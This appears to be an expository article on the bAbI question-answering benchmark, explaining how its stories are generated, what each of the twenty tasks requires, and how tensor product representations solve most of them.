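# The bAbI question-answering tasks: how they are built, how hard they are and what a score on them shows

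## What the bAbI tasks are and how their stories are generated

The bAbI tasks are twenty sets of short, computer-generated stories with questions about them. Researchers use them to test whether a machine learning system can do simple reasoning over a text, such as keeping track of where people and objects are. Facebook AI Research released the tasks in 2015. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) explains their purpose and describes the program that generates them.

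Each task focuses on one skill. Task 1 is about where a person is, Task 7 about how many objects a person is carrying, and Task 19 about how to walk from one room to another. In a typical Task 1 item, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway and Mary then travels to the office. The question is "Where is Mary?" and the correct answer is one word, "office". The story is the sequence of statements that a question is about. A supporting fact is a statement needed to answer the question, here that Mary travels to the office, and any other statement is a distractor. The same group's dialogue tasks, also named bAbI, are a different dataset, and *ParlAI* (Miller, Feng and colleagues, 2017) lists the two separately among the data the software supports.

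### What the authors wanted the tasks to do

The long-term goal was a program that can hold a conversation. Conversations are difficult to grade automatically, but a computer can grade answers to questions immediately, and questions can test almost any ability. Other groups had reasoned the same way. The Allen Institute for AI built its Aristo project around school science exams, and the MCTest benchmark offered 660 stories with questions. Weston and colleagues objected that a single question in these collections requires several abilities at once, which may include working out whom a pronoun refers to, drawing a deduction and using common sense, so researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer which ability is missing.

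The bAbI tasks are modeled on software testing, in which programmers check a large program with many small tests that each exercise one piece of it. Ideally, each task tests one aspect of the intended behavior as simply as possible and independently of the others, and later tests can combine these aspects. The tasks are only approximately independent. For example, Task 9 asks yes-or-no questions about stories that contain a negation, so a system must be able to answer plain yes-or-no questions, which Task 6 tests, before it can pass.

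The researchers who created the tasks also used them to diagnose faults in their own model, the memory network. This neural network stores each statement separately and looks up the relevant ones to answer a question. To their surprise, it failed Task 6. They traced the failure to the formula that scored candidate answers, which was linear and so could not weigh the question, the supporting fact and the word "yes" or "no" jointly. The network passed when they used a nonlinear formula.

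The creators of bAbI also chose artificial stories because they worried that researchers working with real text would get stuck on methods such as counting word sequences. Given enough real text, such simple statistical methods tend to beat elaborate ones, but they come nowhere near understanding.

Each task comes with its own training data, which are meant to contain whatever common sense the test questions require. The Winograd Schema Challenge, by contrast, is a set of two-choice questions that supplies only test items and presupposes background knowledge. Because the bAbI data are self-contained, researchers can measure how many examples a method needs to master a skill. Each answer is one word or a list of words, so it can be graded as right or wrong. The data contain no noise, and anyone who reads the language can in principle answer every question without a background in logic.

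The tasks test learning. Weston and colleagues point out that answering the questions with hand-written rules for the stories' small world would miss the purpose, even if it worked. They also ask researchers to run one model on all twenty tasks without adjusting it for each, and then to try the same model on real-world data.

The strongest claim in the 2015 paper is its postulate that any system aiming at full understanding of text must do well on all twenty tasks. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) had already called good performance in an early version of the simulated world a prerequisite for systems that are to work in real environments. A learner that fails a task will probably also fail real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, but a learner that passes all twenty is not necessarily close to full reasoning.

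No experiment in the paper tests this postulate. It is plausible because the tasks are so elementary, and it is hard to see how a program that loses track of which room Mary is in could follow a news report. The postulate is weaker when a system fails for a reason that has little to do with the skill being tested. For example, the original memory network could output only one word, so on Task 8 it could not correctly answer questions that called for a list of several objects, even if it had tracked the story correctly. It reached 77% accuracy on that task, below the paper's 95% pass mark.

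### Training, testing and prompting

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes these numbers so that the model makes fewer mistakes on the training set, a set of examples with known answers. Researchers then measure the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, on a separate test set. In the bAbI tasks, one generator produces both sets, so the test stories are new to the model but of the same kind as the training stories.

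For each question, the training set gives the answer and marks the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to reach it. Under strong supervision a model trains on both the answers and these marks, and under weak supervision it trains on the answers alone. It never receives the marks at test time. Weston and colleagues treat a strongly supervised result as an upper bound on what the same kind of model should reach with weak supervision. They acknowledge that their best models used far stronger supervision than is typically realistic, because few real texts come with the relevant sentences marked. Accuracy figures for the two settings are therefore comparable only if the type of supervision is stated.

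The systems of 2015 mostly had to learn everything from the bAbI training set, including that "journeyed" and "went" mean the same thing. Later systems often start from a pretrained language model, one that has already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds in *Dyna-bAbI*. They took two architectures designed for bAbI and trained them from scratch, with 200 passes over the data. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, T5, by continuing its training on the bAbI questions for 12 passes.

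Prompting a pretrained model involves no training on the tasks. The researcher puts the story and the question into the model's input, usually after some instructions, and takes the continuation as the answer. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, each bAbI question follows the same worked example, and the model is meant to answer by copying a single word from the story.

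Training a model from scratch shows whether a method can acquire a skill from a given number of examples, which is what the tasks were built to measure. Prompting a language model shows whether it already has the skill, or something that passes for it, and leaves the training set almost unused. The 2015 paper already placed methods that use outside data in a separate group, labeled "external resources", and a prompted language model belongs in that group.

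### The simulated world

A single simulation underlies all twenty tasks. It works like a text adventure, a computer game in which the player types commands such as "get lamp" and reads a description of the result. The 2014 version by Weston and colleagues had four characters, three objects and five rooms, and the characters could only walk about, pick things up and drop them. Weston and colleagues noted that its language lacked features such as pronouns ("He picked up the milk") and joint subjects ("John and Fred went to the kitchen"). A year later, Tasks 11 and 12 covered these two features, respectively.

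The world of the 2015 version consists mainly of locations, objects and people, each with an internal state. A person's state includes their location and a condition such as hunger. An object's state includes its location, size, color and whether it is edible, and a table or box may have other things on or inside it. For each location, the program stores which places adjoin it and in which direction.

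Entities change state only through actions. A person in the simulation has these commands available:

- `go`, followed by a location;
- `get`, followed by an object and, if necessary, the thing to take it from;
- `put`, followed by an object and the thing to put it in or on;
- `give`, followed by an object and the person who receives it;
- `drop`, followed by an object;
- `set`, followed by an entity and its new state;
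- `look`, `inventory` and `examine`, the usual text-adventure commands for inspecting one's surroundings, one's possessions and an object.

Constraints keep the sequence of actions coherent. Nobody can get an object that they or someone else already has, drop an object they do not have, or go to a place that is not connected to where they are. Within these limits, people follow any rules the task supplies, such as that a hungry person may look for food, and otherwise carry out valid actions at random. The published code, documented in *bAbI tasks*, likewise checks that each action is valid before performing it. Every fact in the code must come from an action, so for a sentence in which nobody acts, such as "John is in the garden", an entity named "god" sets John's location.

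Each task permits only the actions it needs. Task 1 uses only `go`, and Task 2 uses `go`, `get` and `drop`. Tamari and colleagues describe a task by its concept set, C = E ∪ L ∪ Q, where E is the set of events that can occur, L is the set of special linguistic constructions and Q is the set of question types. For Task 1, E contains only movement, L is empty and Q contains only "Where is" followed by a person. Task 6 also uses movement but has yes-or-no questions. Task 11 has the same movement and question type as Task 1 but adds pronouns to L.

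The tasks often differ from one another in a single element. The original program does not let users freely recombine these elements, because a separate hard-coded script produces each task. Tamari and colleagues therefore wrote a new generator in Python that reads the choice of elements from a configuration file.

### From commands to sentences and answers

Each run of the simulation produces a list of commands, such as `joe get milk` followed by `joe go office`. In the ordinary data, a simple grammar turns each command into an English sentence. Questions could also be asked about the commands directly, and the published code has an option to print stories in bare symbols.

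The grammar works by substitution. For `get`, the program chooses among "picked up", "got", "grabbed" and "took", and for `drop`, among "dropped", "left", "discarded" and "put down". Task 11 can also replace a name with a pronoun, such as "Daniel" with "he", and Task 14 adds time expressions such as "yesterday". The published code does this with sentence templates. It finds all the templates that fit the next command or next few commands and picks one at random.

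Because the generator chooses phrases at random, "went back to", one of the phrases for `go`, can appear when the person has not been to the place before. In one Task 1 story, the first sentence that mentions Daniel has him going "back" to the hallway. The word "back" carries no information in these stories, and a system that takes it literally will infer an earlier visit that the text never mentions.

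The answers require no human annotator, because the program keeps the state of the simulated world in memory and can look up where the milk is at the moment of the question. Finding the supporting facts takes more bookkeeping, because the world contains facts that a reader cannot yet know from the story. According to *bAbI tasks*, the code keeps a second record of what a reader could know so far. If the reader already knows that John is in the kitchen, the action "John grabs the milk" adds the fact that the milk is in the kitchen too. The record follows some basic logic. A person can be in at most one place, so a reader who learns that John is in the garden also knows that he is not in the kitchen. The code stores each piece of knowledge with the actions it came from, and these actions become the supporting facts.

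The published code for generating new stories is a rewrite of the program that produced the official data. It cannot reproduce those data exactly, but its authors report obtaining very similar results with it.

### A Task 2 story line by line

Task 2 asks where an object is, which no line of the story gives directly. The table follows a real story from the data, reprinted in Smerity's *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*. The left column shows each line as it appears in the data file, and the next gives the corresponding command, which the file does not contain. The remaining columns show what a reader can know about the world after that line, with a dash for anything the text has not yet established.

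| Line in the file | Command | John | Mary | Sandra | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 John moved to the bedroom. | `john go bedroom` | bedroom | – | – | – |
| 2 Mary grabbed the football there. | `mary get football` | bedroom | – | – | with Mary |
| 3 Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. | `sandra go bedroom` | bedroom | – | bedroom | with Mary |
| 4 Sandra went back to the hallway. | `sandra go hallway` | bedroom | – | hallway | with Mary |
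| 5 Mary moved to the garden. | `mary go garden` | bedroom | garden | hallway | with Mary, in the garden |
| 6 Mary journeyed to the office. | `mary go office` | bedroom | office | hallway | with Mary, in the office |
| 7 Where is the football? office 2 6 | `where football` | bedroom | office | hallway | with Mary, in the office |

The answer is "office", and the numbers 2 and 6 after it identify the supporting facts. Line 2 shows that Mary has the football, and line 6 gives her location. Line 5 also concerns Mary, but line 6 supersedes it, so it counts as a distractor along with the lines about John and Sandra. The "there" in line 2 is ambiguous, though this doesn't affect the answer. No earlier sentence gives Mary's location, and a reader might take the word to mean the bedroom in line 1.

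The question is hard because the line with the answer does not mention the football. A system that looks for the statement most similar to the question will find line 2, which contains no place name. It then has to take Mary's name from that line and search again. Each search is a hop, so a memory network needs two hops for Task 2.

A system can't always find an object by following the person who picked it up to their latest location. In a story from Weston and colleagues' 2014 paper, Joe picks up the milk in the kitchen, takes it to the office, leaves it there and goes on to the bathroom. The milk is still in the office, so the system also has to take into account that Joe put it down and identify his last move before that.

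The data files are plain text with one statement or question per line. Each line begins with a number, and when the numbering returns to 1 a new story has begun. On a question line, tab characters separate the question, the answer and the supporting-fact numbers:

```
7 Where is the football? [tab] office [tab] 2 6
```

Many stories contain several questions, each about the statements above it. The questions also take up line numbers, which is easy to overlook in a script. *BabiQa*, the dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, shows a fifteen-line Task 1 story with a question on every third line. The last question asks where Sandra is, and its supporting fact is line 8, in which Sandra goes to the bathroom. A script that deletes the questions and then takes the eighth remaining statement will instead return the one about Daniel going to the office. Supporting facts are also not always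 listed in ascending order. For example, a Task 17 question that Smerity prints lists them as "2 1".

### How small the world is

Task 1 is small enough for a complete count, which thomlake, in *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, carried out. Its stories feature four people (John, Mary, Sandra and Daniel) and six places (bathroom, bedroom, office, hallway, kitchen and garden). There are five verb phrases: "went to", "went back to", "moved to", "journeyed to" and "travelled to". Every statement combines one of each, so the number of possible statements is

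4 × 5 × 6 = 120.

The task uses 19 words in total, including those in the questions. Since the five verb phrases are interchangeable, the 120 statements express only 24 facts, one for each pairing of a person with a place.

The smaller release of Task 1 has 200 training stories. If each has ten statements, like the one on the Hugging Face page, the training set contains about 2,000 statements, or roughly 17 for every statement that could occur. Every sentence in the test therefore almost certainly appears many times in training, and only the order and combination are new. This fits the aim of keeping the data self-contained, and it means that a good score on Task 1 is no evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar words or phrasing.

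The other tasks are only slightly larger. Weston and colleagues report a vocabulary of 150 words and say that a task typically has four people, six locations and three objects. Still, *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) reports that stories range from 3 to 229 sentences. In the longest stories, a few people keep walking through a few rooms with the same few objects, so the extra length adds distractors but little variety.

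Opinions differ on whether the small world of the stories is a fault. The 2015 paper that introduced the tasks accepts it in exchange for control, and acknowledges that the sentences are short, with little nesting, and that the tasks should complement real data. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-end Dialog Systems* (2016), also from Facebook's research group, calls the same tests very small and raises concerns about the kind of method they might encourage. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) says the limited vocabulary makes the tasks suitable for systematic evaluation but may limit how far results generalize. A world that can be listed in full is an advantage for finding out why a new architecture fails, but a liability when someone cites the score as a measure of reading ability.

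### The Hindi and shuffled versions

The release contains the twenty tasks in English, in Hindi, and in a "shuffled" form of the English that people can no longer read. Each form comes in a version with 1,000 training questions per task and a version with 10,000. The Hindi and shuffled forms are meant to show whether a method relies on resources beyond the training set. A method that learns only from the training set should do about equally well on all three forms, because it treats "kitchen" as an arbitrary symbol. A method that uses existing English tools, such as a parser, should do worse on the Hindi and shuffled forms. Weston and colleagues compare this to learning a language for the first time. They ran experiments only on the English data, so the paper does not test these predictions.

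The 2015 paper says the shuffled form has shuffled words, while *BabiQa* says it has shuffled letters. The program almost certainly shuffled letters. Task 4 contains pairs of questions such as "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", which use the same words in a different order and have different answers, so nobody could solve the task if the word order were shuffled. The sizes on the Hugging Face page are also consistent with shuffled letters, since the shuffled test sets for Tasks 17 to 20 are exactly the same size in bytes as the English ones.

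The Hindi version is not a sentence-by-sentence translation of the English one. Task 3 has 167 training stories in Hindi and 200 in English, and Task 13 has 125 in Hindi and 200 in English. A small difference between a system's English and Hindi scores may therefore come from differences between the stories.

The shuffled form has gained a new use with pretrained language models, which know English before they see a bAbI story. Scrambling the words removes most of that advantage, so a large drop in score from the English to the shuffled form would indicate that much of the English score depends on prior knowledge of the language.

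## The twenty tasks and what each one requires

The twenty tasks differ in the operation needed to get from the story to the answer. The table gives each task's official number and name, with a shortened example in the style of the data. Names vary slightly between sources (Task 14 is "Time manipulation" in the published generator, *bAbI tasks*), so the number is the safer way to identify a task.

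| No. | Name | Short example, with the answer in italics | Operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single supporting fact | Mary moved to the garden. Where is Mary? *garden* | Find the person's latest move |
| 2 | Two supporting facts | Mary got the milk. Mary went to the office. Where is the milk? *office* | Find who has the object, then where that person is |
| 3 | Three supporting facts | John took the milk. John went to the garden. John went to the office. Where was the milk before the office? *garden* | Rebuild the sequence of places the object has been |
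| 4 | Two-argument relations | The garden is south of the kitchen. What is the kitchen north of? *garden* | Tell the two places apart by word order and know which directions are opposites |
| 5 | Three-argument relations | Jeff gave the milk to Bill. Who received the milk? *Bill* | Tell giver, object and receiver apart |
| 6 | Yes/no questions | John went to the office. Is John in the kitchen? *no* | Find the person's place and compare it with the one in the question |
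| 7 | Counting | Mary took the apple. Mary got the football. How many objects is Mary carrying? *two* | Add pick-ups and subtract drops |
| 8 | Lists/sets | Mary took the apple. Mary got the football. What is Mary carrying? *apple,football* | Keep a list of what the person holds |
| 9 | Simple negation | Sandra is no longer in the kitchen. Is Sandra in the kitchen? *no* | Read a statement that something is false |
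| 10 | Indefinite knowledge | Julie is either in the park or the cinema. Is Julie in the park? *maybe* | Keep two possibilities open |
| 11 | Basic coreference | Mary went to the kitchen. After that she went to the garden. Where is Mary? *garden* | Link a pronoun to one person |
| 12 | Conjunction | Mary and John went to the garden. Where is John? *garden* | Apply one statement to two people |
| 13 | Compound coreference | Mary and John went to the kitchen. Then they moved to the garden. Where is John? *garden* | Link "they" to two people |
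| 14 | Time reasoning | This morning Bill went to the park. Yesterday Bill went to the school. Where was Bill before the park? *school* | Sort events by their time expressions |
| 15 | Basic deduction | Mice are afraid of wolves. Emily is a mouse. What is Emily afraid of? *wolf* | Apply a general statement to one animal |
| 16 | Basic induction | Lily is a frog. Lily is green. Greg is a frog. What color is Greg? *green* | Carry a property from one animal to another of its kind |
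| 17 | Positional reasoning | The red sphere is above the triangle. The triangle is above the blue square. Is the blue square below the red sphere? *yes* | Combine relative positions in two dimensions |
| 18 | Size reasoning | The box fits in the chest. The chest fits in the suitcase. Does the suitcase fit in the box? *no* | Chain comparisons of size |
| 19 | Path finding | The den is west of the kitchen. The garden is south of the den. How do you go from the kitchen to the garden? *w,s* | Search a map for a route |
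| 20 | Agent's motivations | Yann is tired. Where will Yann go? *bedroom* | Recall which room goes with which state |

### Tracking people and objects (Tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5)

Task 1 requires finding one statement, the latest in which the person moves. It also relies on a rule that the stories never state, that a person who arrives in one room is no longer in the previous one. Task 2 relies on two more unstated rules: an object goes wherever its holder goes, and a dropped object stays where it is until someone picks it up. Lee, He and colleagues (2015) spell out these rules in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, where they sort the twenty tasks by logical structure.

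Task 3 asks where an object was earlier in the story. To answer where the apple was before the hallway, a system has to rebuild the apple's trajectory, the ordered list of places it has been. The table does this for a bAbI story that Lee and colleagues reprint, leaving out the lines about other people and about a football that Daniel also carries.

| Line | What Daniel does | Apple's trajectory so far |
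|---|---|---|
| 2 | takes the apple | unknown |
| 4 | travels to the bedroom | bedroom |
| 6 | goes to the hallway | bedroom, hallway |
| 12 | travels to the office | bedroom, hallway, office |
| 13 | goes back to the bedroom | bedroom, hallway, office, bedroom |
| 15 | goes back to the hallway | bedroom, hallway, office, bedroom, hallway |
| 17 | drops the apple | ends in the hallway |

The first question, on line 7, is where the apple was before the hallway. By then the apple has gone from the bedroom to the hallway, so the answer is "bedroom", with supporting facts 2, 6 and 4. The question on line 19 is where the apple was before the office, and the answer is "hallway", with supporting facts 17, 12 and 6. In both cases, the first supporting fact links the apple to Daniel, the second is his arrival in the room named in the question, and the third is his arrival in the room before that.

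An object can return to a room it was in earlier. Daniel picks up the football in the bedroom on line 5 and brings it back there on line 13. The question on line 14 is where the football was before the bedroom, and the correct answer is "office", so "before the bedroom" means before he brought it back.

In a companion paper, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, reduce this kind of reconstruction to two rules. Write at(x, y, t) for "x is at y at time t":

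- transitivity: if at(x, y, t) and at(y, z, t), then at(x, z, t);
- persistence: if at(x, y, t), then at(x, y, t + 1).

If John picks up an apple and goes to the office, the apple is still with him by persistence, and it is in the office by transitivity. When he later drops it in the kitchen, the system adds the negation of "the apple is at John". This cancels the fact that persistence had carried forward, so the apple's location no longer changes with his.

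Task 5 tracks who has an object instead of which room it is in. In one story Jeff takes the milk and gives it to Bill, so the milk's trajectory is nobody, Jeff, Bill. The questions can be about the giver, the receiver or the object, and a system has to tell these three roles apart even when the sentence reverses their order, as in "Jeff was given the milk by Bill". When several transfers between the same two people fit the question, the correct answer comes from the most recent one, except in a few mislabeled questions.

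### Forms of question and answer (Tasks 6, 7 and 8)

These tasks reuse the stories of the previous group but require a different kind of answer. In Task 6, people pick things up and put them down as in Task 2, but the questions are only about where a person is, so every line about an object is irrelevant. The system must find the person's latest location and compare it with the room in the question.

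Counting in Task 7 needs no record of which objects a person holds. Weston and colleagues suggest adding up the pick-ups and subtracting the drops. Since people in Task 7 can also hand objects to one another, the full sum for a person is

objects held = picked up + received − dropped − given away.

In a story that Lee and colleagues reprint, four lines affect Mary's total:

| Line | Event | Change | Mary's total |
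|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary takes the apple | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | Mary gets the football | +1 | 2 |
| 10 | Mary passes the apple to John | −1 | 1 |
| 11 | Mary leaves the football | −1 | 0 |

The question on lines 3, 6, 9 and 12 is how many objects Mary is carrying, and the answers are "one", "one", "two" and "none". The count is reliable because people in the simulation can only drop objects they are carrying. All four events are supporting facts for the last question, so the number of lookups needed grows with the story. A memory network that always makes two lookups cannot retrieve all four.

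In Task 8 the system must identify which objects the person holds, because the answer is a list of their names. Lee and colleagues found that the names must be in the order the person acquired the objects. The example in the 2015 paper reverses this order, giving "milk, football" for someone who picked up the football first.

### Negation and uncertainty (Tasks 9 and 10)

Task 9 adds statements that a person is "no longer" in a room to the simple stories of Task 1. It has no double negations. Someone who has left the office could be in any other room, so the strictly correct answer to "Is Fred in the kitchen?" would be "maybe", but the task's only answers are "yes" and "no". Lee and colleagues record such a person's location as "nowhere", so their program answers "no" to every question about whether the person is in a room until the story gives a new location. The program answers every test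 question correctly, so no question in the test set depends on the difference between being elsewhere and being nowhere.

Task 10 adds "maybe" to the possible answers "yes" and "no". A statement may place Bill in either the school or the office, and a system has to store both. Lee and colleagues store a pair of rooms for every person and repeat the room if the location is certain. If the two rooms are identical, the answer is "yes" when the question names that room and "no" otherwise. If they differ, the answer is "maybe" when the question names one of them and "no" otherwise. A later statement that Bill went to the kitchen replaces both rooms with the kitchen.

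### Pronouns and joint subjects (Tasks 11, 12 and 13)

Task 11 has pronouns, Task 12 has two people as the joint subject of a sentence, and Task 13 combines the two with "they". Coreference, the link between a pronoun and the person it stands for, is hard to work out in ordinary text, but in these tasks a pronoun always refers to whoever the previous statement was about. Lee and colleagues handle it by copying the name or names from one line to the next. The data files that define the simulated world give each person a gender, but a system can ignore the difference between "he" and "she" and still get every answer right.

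Mitra and Baral's system, described in *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge* (2016), learned logical rules for these tasks from the training data. For Task 11 it learned five rules, one each for the verbs "go", "travel", "go back", "move" and "journey". Each rule links the pronoun to the person who performed that action in the previous line. The five rules cover all the test data, but Mitra and Baral point out that they would fail on a story with an unfamiliar verb.

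The published generator can add pronouns and joint subjects to any task in which people move around. The user sets how often each should occur with a number between 0 and 1.

### Time expressions (Task 14)

In the tasks about people moving around, the statements normally follow the order of events, but in Task 14 they do not. Each statement in Task 14 has one of four time expressions: "yesterday", "this morning", "this afternoon" or "this evening". In one story Julie goes to the school "this evening" on line 6 and back to the park "this afternoon" on line 7. A system has to sort the events by time before it can say where someone was before or after a given place. Preferring the most recent line works well on Task 1 but not here. No story states the order of the four expressions, so a system must learn it from the training questions or know it already.

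### Inheritance of properties (Tasks 15 and 16)

Task 15 is called deduction and Task 16 is called induction. In logic, a deduction is an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. An induction goes beyond its premises, as when someone who has seen a few white swans concludes that the next one will be white.

Task 15, "basic deduction", does require deduction, though only in a minimal sense. Every question combines one general statement with one statement about an individual. For example, if sheep are afraid of cats and Gertrude is a sheep, then Gertrude is afraid of cats, provided "sheep" means all sheep. In a story that Lee and colleagues reprint, mice are afraid of cats and cats are afraid of sheep, but the answer for Jessica the mouse is just "cat", so a system that continued the chain to "sheep" would be wrong. The general statements also need not match how real animals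 behave (wolves may be afraid of sheep), so a pretrained model has to follow the story over what it knows about animals.

The inference in Task 16 has the form of an induction. For example, if Lily and Brian are rhinos and Brian is white, the expected answer is that Lily is white, although nothing in the story rules out gray rhinos. The task mostly leaves out what makes induction difficult in practice, which is judging how far to trust a sample. One animal is enough evidence, and the expected answer is always a definite color. Once a system has learned from the training set that animals of one kind share a color, it can use this as a premise and answer each question by deduction.

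The exceptions are stories with conflicting evidence. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Bernhard and Lily are green lions, Julius is a yellow lion, and the system must name the color of a fourth lion, Brian. The expected answer is "green", which is the majority color but also the color of the last lion introduced before Brian, so the example does not show which rule the generator follows. A system that used the latest statement about a lion's color would answer "yellow". Lee and colleagues attribute their few errors on the task to this ambiguity.

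Hammer (2015), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks*, shows how the deduction and induction tasks differ using NARS, a general reasoning program that attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each conclusion. In the deduction task, NARS concluded that Gertrude is afraid of wolves with confidence 0.73. In the induction task, it concluded from one other swan that Greg the swan is white, with confidence 0.33. The bAbI answer key does not record this difference. Weston and colleagues concede that a full analysis of induction and deduction is beyond the scope of their work, and they call for later tasks that go deeper.

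### Relations in space and size (Tasks 4, 17 and 18)

In Task 4, two questions can contain the same words but have different answers, so a system must use word order. It must also treat east and west as opposites, because the direction in the question may not appear in the story. Lee and colleagues observe that no story mixes the north–south and east–west axes. The illustration in the 2015 paper does mix them, so it is more complex than the data in that respect.

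Task 17 combines horizontal and vertical relations, and coordinates are the easiest way to solve it. The program in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses one rule for this, which sets the location of A to the location of B plus an offset for the relation between them. The offset is (−1, 0) for "left of", (1, 0) for "right of", (0, 1) for "above" and (0, −1) for "below". For example, in one story the triangle is above the pink rectangle and the blue square is to the left of the triangle, and the question is whether the pink rectangle is to the right of the blue square.

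1. Put the blue square, with which the question compares the rectangle, at (0, 0).
2. The blue square is to the left of the triangle, so the triangle is at (1, 0).
3. The triangle is above the pink rectangle, so the rectangle is at (1, −1).
4. The rectangle's horizontal coordinate is greater than 0, so the answer is "yes".

Only the sign of a coordinate counts. If one object is two steps below another, it is simply "below" it.

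The answer depends on a convention in the data that "above" means exactly above. In everyday English the triangle could be above the rectangle and also somewhat to the right of it, in which case the rectangle might not be to the right of the blue square. A careful reader who answered that the story does not settle the question would be marked wrong, and a system has to learn the convention from examples.

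Task 18 orders objects by size, using the phrases "fits inside", "is bigger than" and "is smaller than". To find out whether the chocolate fits in the box, a system looks for a chain of these comparisons. The chest is bigger than the chocolate and fits inside the box, so the answer is "yes". Lee and colleagues' program answers "no" whenever it finds no chain. This would be a mistake if the story didn't establish which of the two objects is bigger, but the program answers every test question correctly, so no test question of that kind needs a different answer. The published generator has an option for the number of steps in the chain.

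### Finding a route (Task 19)

The statements in Task 19 describe a map, and the answer is a sequence of directions, each abbreviated to its first letter. In an example that Lee and colleagues reprint, the bedroom is south of the hallway, the bathroom is east of the office, the kitchen is west of the garden, the garden is south of the office, and the office is south of the bedroom. The question is how to get from the garden to the bedroom.

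Each statement gives two possible moves. Since the garden is south of the office, one can walk south from the office to the garden or north from the garden to the office. The search starts in the garden and moves outward one step at a time:

| Steps taken | Rooms reached | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen | w |
| 1 | office | n |
| 2 | bathroom, through the office | n,e |
| 2 | bedroom, through the office | n,n |

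The kitchen is a dead end, and the route through the office gives the answer "n,n". The five statements connect six rooms without a loop, so there is only one route and no lengths to compare.

Coordinates alone would not always be enough, because the system also has to find the room in the middle of the path. Suppose the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of the hallway. The kitchen is then one step north and one step west of the den, but the path from the den to the kitchen has to be "west, north", through the hallway, because the story has no room north of the den.

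Weston and colleagues conclude from the failures of their own models that Tasks 17 and 19 call for a general search algorithm. For the released version of Task 19 the search is very small. Lee and colleagues need only try the sixteen possible pairs of directions. Mitra and Baral's system learned two rules that suffice:

- moving in a direction puts you in the room that lies in that direction from where you are;
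- moving also ends your stay in the old room.

It learned them so easily partly because it had already learned from Task 4 that east and west are opposites. The published generator can produce longer routes, which would make the search harder.

### Motives (Task 20)

In Task 20 a person is, for example, hungry or bored, and the questions are where the person will go and why they did something. The answers come from a fixed table in which tired people go to the bedroom, hungry people to the kitchen and bored people to the garden.

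Lee and colleagues classify Task 20 as induction: from "Sumit is bored" and "Sumit journeyed to the garden", a system can conclude that boredom leads to the garden. But in their own example, the question of where Sumit will go comes right after the line saying he is bored, before the story has mentioned the garden, so the system must already know the table that pairs states with places. For this reason, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, which expands the tasks with new names and places, leaves Task 20 out of its training data. A model can memorize the pairs it sees in training, but this doesn't help it with new pairs, so Task 20 comes closer to testing recall than any of the other tasks.

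### Chaining statements by matrix multiplication

Lee and colleagues argue that most of these operations are forms of a single operation. They say almost every statement places a containee in a container. If Mary is in the kitchen and has the football, then Mary belongs to the kitchen and the football belongs to Mary. Belonging is transitive, so the football belongs to the kitchen too.

To make the claim precise, they give each person, object and place a unit vector, which is a list of *d* numbers whose squares sum to 1. They store the statement that x belongs to y as the outer product x yᵀ, a *d* × *d* matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of x times the *j*th number of y. This is a form of tensor product representation, which Smolensky developed in 1990 for encoding structured information in vectors.

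Write f for the football, m for Mary and g for the garden. "Mary got the football" becomes f mᵀ, and "Mary travelled to the garden" becomes m gᵀ. To find out where Mary is, the program multiplies a statement by mᵀ from the left:

mᵀ (m gᵀ) = (mᵀ m) gᵀ = gᵀ,

because the product of a vector of length 1 with itself is 1. For a statement about John the result is close to zero, because the vectors for different people are nearly perpendicular. The program takes the most recent statement whose result has a length of about 1, and this solves Task 1.

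For Task 2 it multiplies two statements:

(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀ m) gᵀ = f gᵀ.

Multiplying the two matrices removes Mary and leaves the statement that the football belongs to the garden. In the simplest case, the vectors are f = (1, 0, 0) for the football, m = (0, 1, 0) for Mary and g = (0, 0, 1) for the garden. Then f mᵀ is a matrix of zeros with a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and m gᵀ has its 1 in row 2, column 3. Their product has a 1 in row 1, column 3, which is f gᵀ. When Mary drops the football, the program stores f gᵀ as a new statement. If she then goes to the kitchen, the latest entry for the football still gives the garden as its location.

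The remaining containee–container tasks need only small additions. For Task 3, the program packs Mary's new and previous rooms into one vector, which it can later unpack to recover her trajectory. It does the same with owners for Task 5, and with pairs of people or rooms for the tasks with "and", "or" and "they". In Task 16, with ℓ for lion, y for Lily and n for green, the product (ℓ yᵀ)(y nᵀ) = ℓ nᵀ means that lions are green. Smolensky and colleagues later showed that these methods follow from a general procedure for turning rules of predicate logic into operations on such arrays.

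Tasks 17 and 19 do not fit the pattern because they involve several relations, such as "north of" and "east of", which a single kind of belonging cannot express. For Task 19, Lee and colleagues introduce a matrix for each direction, N, E, S and W, where N is the inverse of S and E the inverse of W. In the example above, the garden is S times the office and the office is S times the bedroom, so the bedroom is N N times the garden, and the route is north, north. Task 17 needs different matrices because "below" twice is still "below". The matrix B for "below" must therefore satisfy B² = B, and the only invertible matrix with that property is the identity, which changes nothing. The program instead keeps separate blocks of numbers for above, below, left and right, and checks each relation from both sides.

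The program scored 100% on the test data for eighteen tasks, including Tasks 17 and 19. It scored 99.8% on Task 5 and 99.5% on Task 16. The best earlier systems in the comparison reached 72% on Task 17 and 36% on Task 19. Lee and colleagues conjecture that these two tasks were hard because they involve several relations, each with its own chains, while the other eighteen involve only one.

The conjecture fits the pattern of failures, but Lee and colleagues do not test it by varying only the number of relations. Weston and colleagues attribute the same failures to the lack of search, and both explanations could be right. The amount of training data also matters. Neural Reasoner, a network that revises the question over several layers, did far better on both tasks with 10,000 training examples than with 1,000.

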